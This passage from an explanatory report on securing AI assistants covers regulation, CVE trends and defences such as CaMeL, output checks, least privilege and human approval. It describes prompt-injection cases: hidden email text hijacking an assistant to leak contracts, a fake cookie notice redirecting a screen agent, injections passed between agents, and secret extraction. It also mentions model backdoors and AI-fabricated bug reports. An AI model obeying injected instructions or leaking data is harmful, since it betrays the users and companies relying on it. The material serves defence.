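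### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act combines the two positions. Article 15 sets a general duty of cyber security for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against weaknesses specific to AI, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

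These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Bieringer and colleagues object that it defines these by the harm they cause rather than the security weakness behind them. If the researcher found the hidden paragraph before any attacker did, there would be no harm to report. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper on the reporting tool, notes that the tool doesn't yet prepare reports in the form regulators require.

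NIST and ETSI, a European standards body, publish voluntary guidance. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats them as a separate subject, with categories such as evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. But a NIST draft from December 2025 fits AI into the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. ETSI turned the UK government's code of practice into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's premise that AI has some risks of its own, but many of its requirements are familiar, such as keeping an inventory of components and controlling who can change them.

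Criminal law is less settled. The main US anti-hacking law largely concerns accessing a computer without permission, and a person who sends the company a hostile email may not have done that. Musser and colleagues advised against a new law because other laws probably already cover malicious attacks on AI, and a ban on fooling models could outlaw too much harmless behaviour.

### What the records show

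A sceptic can point out that most recorded flaws in AI systems are ordinary software flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries in the CVE catalogue from 2021 to 2025. Only 1.57% related to AI. Two-thirds of those, about 1,340 entries, were traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on. The other 670 or so involved attacks on AI itself, and most of the effort to record such flaws began only in 2024.

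The catalogue is a poor measure of how common model flaws are because its rules exclude many of them. Nguyen and colleagues studied developers' discussions, which have a different bias, but the problems they found were also mostly conventional. Together these records are good evidence that a company with limited time should first secure the ordinary software around its model. They are much less useful for judging how much harm attacks on models could do.

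### The surge of 2026

AI has also changed the security of conventional software by finding flaws in its code. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another count was slightly lower. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. The daily average rose from about 132 to 316. In the spring, a specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) had forecast 70,135 for the whole year, well above another forecast of 50,000.

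VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches by many researchers and companies. Anthropic's well-publicised programme accounted for only 442 entries by early November, less than half a percent of the total.

The number of attacks has grown more slowly. The Next Web reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws known to be exploited grew 10% from the previous six months, while new entries grew 45%.

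Google's figures are less reassuring. Its analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). At that pace, the annual total would rise by about two-thirds. VulnCheck found that 1.4% of the year's entries were exploited, which is far more than 141, so Google's criteria must be much stricter. Neither count includes attacks that nobody has noticed.

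The number of people available to check and repair the flaws hasn't kept up. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), for which more than 700 people registered, described duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws that an AI had made up. They said much of the work of handling these reports falls on open-source maintainers with little money or time. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a CISA official telling security leaders that they must be able to argue for never patching some flaws.

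This weakens one contrast between AI models and conventional software. Musser and colleagues expected developers to leave AI models in service with known vulnerabilities, but many organisations now have to do the same with conventional software. They often lack the time to install a software fix, whereas a complete fix for a model may not exist.

AI can also help repair code. At the July forum, a speaker from the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. The companies must have a person validate each finding and must include a proposed fix where feasible.

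## Which defences work against which property?

A complete fix for a model may not exist, so the company has to run its assistant safely with some flaws still in it. Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. He recommends this even when nobody is attacking. The limits have to be outside the model, in ordinary code, file permissions and company procedures, because an attacker who misleads the model may also get it to ignore limits inside it.

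### Making the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this principle to prompt injection. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison (2025), who explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. He suggested using two models, one that has tools but never sees outside text, and one that reads outside text but has no tools. For the employee's request about delivery dates, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

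1. The planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It stores the passages from the search with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reading model summarises the passages. The interpreter gives the summary the labels of the passages behind it.
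4. Before sending the mail, the interpreter checks a rule, for instance that the address comes from a trusted source and that the recipient may read the content. If the check fails, it blocks the message or asks the employee.

The program might be only three lines long:

```
passages = search_index("supplier delivery dates")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the agreed dates", passages)
send_mail(to=address_book("Maria"), body=summary)
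```

The attacker's hidden paragraph reaches the reading model and may well mislead it. But that model can only return text, and the program has no code to forward contracts.

Using two models isn't enough. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address in the supplier's last email. The attacker could then get the reading model to return a different address, and the program would send the summary there. Willison credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw in his proposal. In CaMeL, the address keeps the label of the email it came from, so the rule for sending mail catches it.

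Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how such labels combine. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If the employee, Maria and Tom may read a contract, and the employee, Maria and Priya may read an email, the readers of a summary of both are

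$$\{\text{employee, Maria, Tom}\} \cap \{\text{employee, Maria, Priya}\} = \{\text{employee, Maria}\}$$

### What CaMeL guarantees

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on these tasks, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues completed 49 of the 97 with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and they expect stronger planning models to do better. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the original completion rate as 67%. CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

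By the rule of three, no successes in 629 random attempts would show only that the success rate is below about 0.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 0.1% on a different test without any such design. The better evidence for CaMeL is the design itself, because outside text cannot add an action to the plan, however cleverly an attacker words it. This guarantee has limits:

- Outside text can still change the content of a message. The summary could give Maria a false delivery date or, as Tallam and Miller warn, repeat a hidden instruction that she then follows herself.
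- The planning model can't plan some tasks in advance. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever Maria's last email says, nobody can write the program without reading the email.
- CaMeL trusts the employee's request and the tools. A request copied from a phishing message or a poisoned tool description goes straight to the planning model.
- Secrets can leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page as many times as some secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.
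- Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble with such policies himself.

Kolluri and colleagues propose a workaround for the second problem. Their agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of outside text, and it then treats that text as trusted. If Maria's email lists ten jobs, the employee approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. The approval screen would have to show everything the model will read, including any white text on a white background.

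### Extending the design

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every support ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues added a program that checks the entire plan against such rules before anything runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries again.

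Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't predict what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes separate branches for situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering a page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent could do, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

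An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) hides the untrusted parts of each page, such as reviews and advertisements, and has the planner write a program for only the next action. On 400 tasks on simulated websites, its agent succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for the CaMeL version, but took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. The tests included only ordinary tasks, so the argument for its security depends on the design and on hand-written rules about which parts of a page to trust.

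The guarantee can also break when protected agents assign each other tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a team in which one agent included a summary of outside data in its instructions to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, including an attacker's instruction to email the data out. Their solution sends outside data between agents separately from the instructions. In a broader test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the new method.

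### Checking what comes out

Ordinary code can also check a model's output before anyone receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks with defences that depend on the model. The researchers put three secrets, such as an access code, into the standing instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and revised them according to the replies. Each leaked secret added 0.3 to a score out of 1, and a score of 0.9 or more counted as a critical leak.

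| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening users' messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking users' text as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Stating the rules at the start and the end | 277 |
| Checking the output | None in 500 |
| All of these defences together | None in 500 |
| All except the output check | None in 500 |

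The output check blocked any reply that contained text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, for 500 rounds each, and recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

They conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. However, the last row of the table shows that without the output check, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.1, which is too low to include any of the secrets.

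The output check's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the program that counted the leaks searched for exact text, as the check did. A reply that spelled a secret backwards or put it into code would have passed the check, and the program would not have counted it as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

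The task also suited this defence because the check only had to look for known text, while the program screening users' messages had to recognise every possible way of asking for it. But the company can't list every confidential fact in 10,000 documents, and a summary of a contract may not repeat any of its sentences. For the assistant, output checks work better on things with an exact form, such as the recipient's address or a link to an outside website, which is how data escaped in EchoLeak. Deep and colleagues advise simply keeping passwords and access codes out of the model's input.

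### Narrowing what goes in

A system can also limit what one model passes to another. In Choudhary and colleagues' design, the model that reads untrusted text must give each answer in a preset form, such as yes or no, a number, or a choice from a list. If the answer has to be free text, the system can copy it into a message but never passes it to the planner.

Fixed formats make part of the input space small enough to test. A delivery date within the next year has only 365 possible values, so a tester can try the rest of the system with every one. An attacker can still supply the wrong date, but can't use a date to give the planner instructions. About half of the queries in Choudhary and colleagues' tests needed free text, so fixed formats work for only some tasks. Randomised smoothing can give image classifiers a guarantee against small changes to an image, but it gives no comparable guarantee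 for an email.

### Fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires. If an AI assistant runs with the permissions of the employee using it, a hijacked request can reach only documents that employee is allowed to open. An assistant that only answers questions about contracts doesn't need an email tool.

Limiting an assistant's access to what it needs works whatever is wrong with the model, including a backdoor that nobody has found. But it cannot prevent misuse of the access that remains. As Tallam and Miller point out, if an assistant is allowed to send email, an attacker can still use email to take data out.

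Restricting an agent also takes effort and reduces its flexibility. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on designs by 11 researchers that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

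Ordinary users may not be the right people to write the rules. In the initial sample for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went too far) than people who approved actions one at a time. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

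### Asking a person

Many agents ask the user before they do anything risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

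An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was announcing that this classifier would replace manual approval by default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. In the study of user-written rules, people who approved actions one at a time refused about 60% of those that overreached. The classifier missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, designed to get past it.

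Users cannot judge some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases the actions went through automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests.

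Refusing an agent's requests may not help if the agent can find another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests. The agent then tried a different approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had set.

Human approval is probably more useful when the system asks for it less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that always blocks some actions, always allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest, based on how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Kolluri and colleagues found that labels like CaMeL's reduced the number of approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without lowering the share of completed tasks. People may pay more attention to plans than to single commands, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see.

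### Limiting repeated attempts

A rate limit slows attacks that only work occasionally. At ten messages per round, the attacker in Deep and colleagues' test needed about 390 messages to break the weakest defence and 2,770 to break the strongest one that failed. With a limit of 20 messages a day, those attacks would take about three weeks and four and a half months respectively. An attacker with ten accounts could do it in a tenth of the time, and one who can practise on a copy of the base model may need only one message.

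Limits on how much data can leave are more reliable, because they work even if an attacker's first attempt succeeds. The intruder at Cloudflare copied the company's support cases in just over three minutes. If the assistant can attach only five documents an hour, a successful attacker gets very little before anyone can notice.

### Signatures, lists and second suppliers

A signature shows that a model file is unchanged, not that the model is safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to keep a bill of materials, which lists every component in their AI systems, and a register of the model versions they have tested and approved.

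A list of a system's components helps most after something goes wrong. When attackers published the malicious versions of LiteLLM, a company with an up-to-date list could have searched it for two version numbers instead of examining every machine, as long as the list included packages installed by other packages. But a list cannot show whether a component is safe. A model with a backdoor would still appear under its correct name and version. The list is also only as accurate as the information from suppliers.

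Using models from several suppliers can reduce or increase risk, depending on how a company combines them. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on each of two models, and their failures are independent. If both models must approve a message before it leaves, the attack works 1% of the time. If sales uses one model and finance the other, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of getting into at least one department, but only a 1% chance of getting into both.

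Failures are seldom fully independent, though. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker eventually beat all seven models on many of the same tasks. Foerster and colleagues used a second, independent model to check what the first one saw on the screen, but an advertisement with subtly altered pixels got past both. The version with the extra check used 6.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

### Keeping less data

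An attacker can't steal a document from the assistant if the assistant doesn't have it. Deleting data works equally well against a hostile email, a malicious package and a dishonest employee, and it also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If the company deletes conversation logs after 30 days instead of two years, a thief gets about 4% as many logs. However, employees can't search deleted data, and developers have fewer logs for investigating faults.

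The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends removing training data the model doesn't need and anonymising the rest, or using invented examples based on the real ones. These steps do not prevent extraction attacks, but they make the extracted data less harmful. Differential privacy can limit what a model reveals about any one record, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate. The company's simplest option is not to fine-tune on old emails.

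### Choosing measures for the assistant

The earlier example, with 500 hostile messages a year that each have a 0.1% chance of working, can help rank these measures, and the table applies them to it one at a time. The figures for the two kinds of approval use the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with coding commands. The figure for the mail tool assumes that the restriction stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed.

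| Measure | Chance of a leak | Expected loss in documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 3,936 |
| Enforce file permissions in the index | 39.4% | 157 |
| Restrict where the assistant can send mail | 4.9% | 488 |
| Automated check of each action | 5.4% | 535 |
| Delete half of the documents | 39.4% | 1,968 |
| Employee approves each action | 35.1% | 3,509 |

The company should start with file permissions, which have the largest effect and don't block anything employees are entitled to see. Next, it should let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the company's address book or typed by the employee, and stop answers from loading outside links. Together, these two measures reduce the expected loss to about 20 documents.

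Neither helps if a malicious package copies the whole database. To reduce that risk, the company should delete documents and logs it no longer needs, pin its software to exact versions, and load models only from files that can't run code. It should also keep a component list so it can react quickly when a supplier has a problem.

An automated check of each action comes next, with employees approving only the few that nobody could undo, such as mail to a new outside address. A design like CaMeL could prevent hijacking more reliably, but CaMeL left 33% to 70% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks unfinished. An unprotected agent also fails some of those tasks. The company could use such a design for routine requests with predictable steps, such as the summary for Maria. Rate limits and a more resistant model are worth having but shouldn't be the main protection. A second supplier can wait, because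 it costs a lot and may fail at the same time as the first.

None of these measures makes the model easier to understand. They also do little to reduce the randomness of its outputs, but a rule in ordinary code can give the same answer every time, which limits what a harmful output can do. The input space shrinks only where fixed formats replace free text. Elsewhere, the company can only limit the consequences of a bad input. The company has the most direct control over concentrated data, because it can delete some of the data and restore the permissions on the rest.

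The company has partial control over its upstream dependencies. It can remove packages it doesn't need and choose when to update the others, but it can't remove a backdoor in a base model if it doesn't know the backdoor is there. CaMeL would keep a trigger in a supplier's email away from the planning model. If the trigger were an ordinary word that employees use in their own requests, it would still reach that model, and only the rules on each action and the limits on access would protect the company's files from the backdoor.
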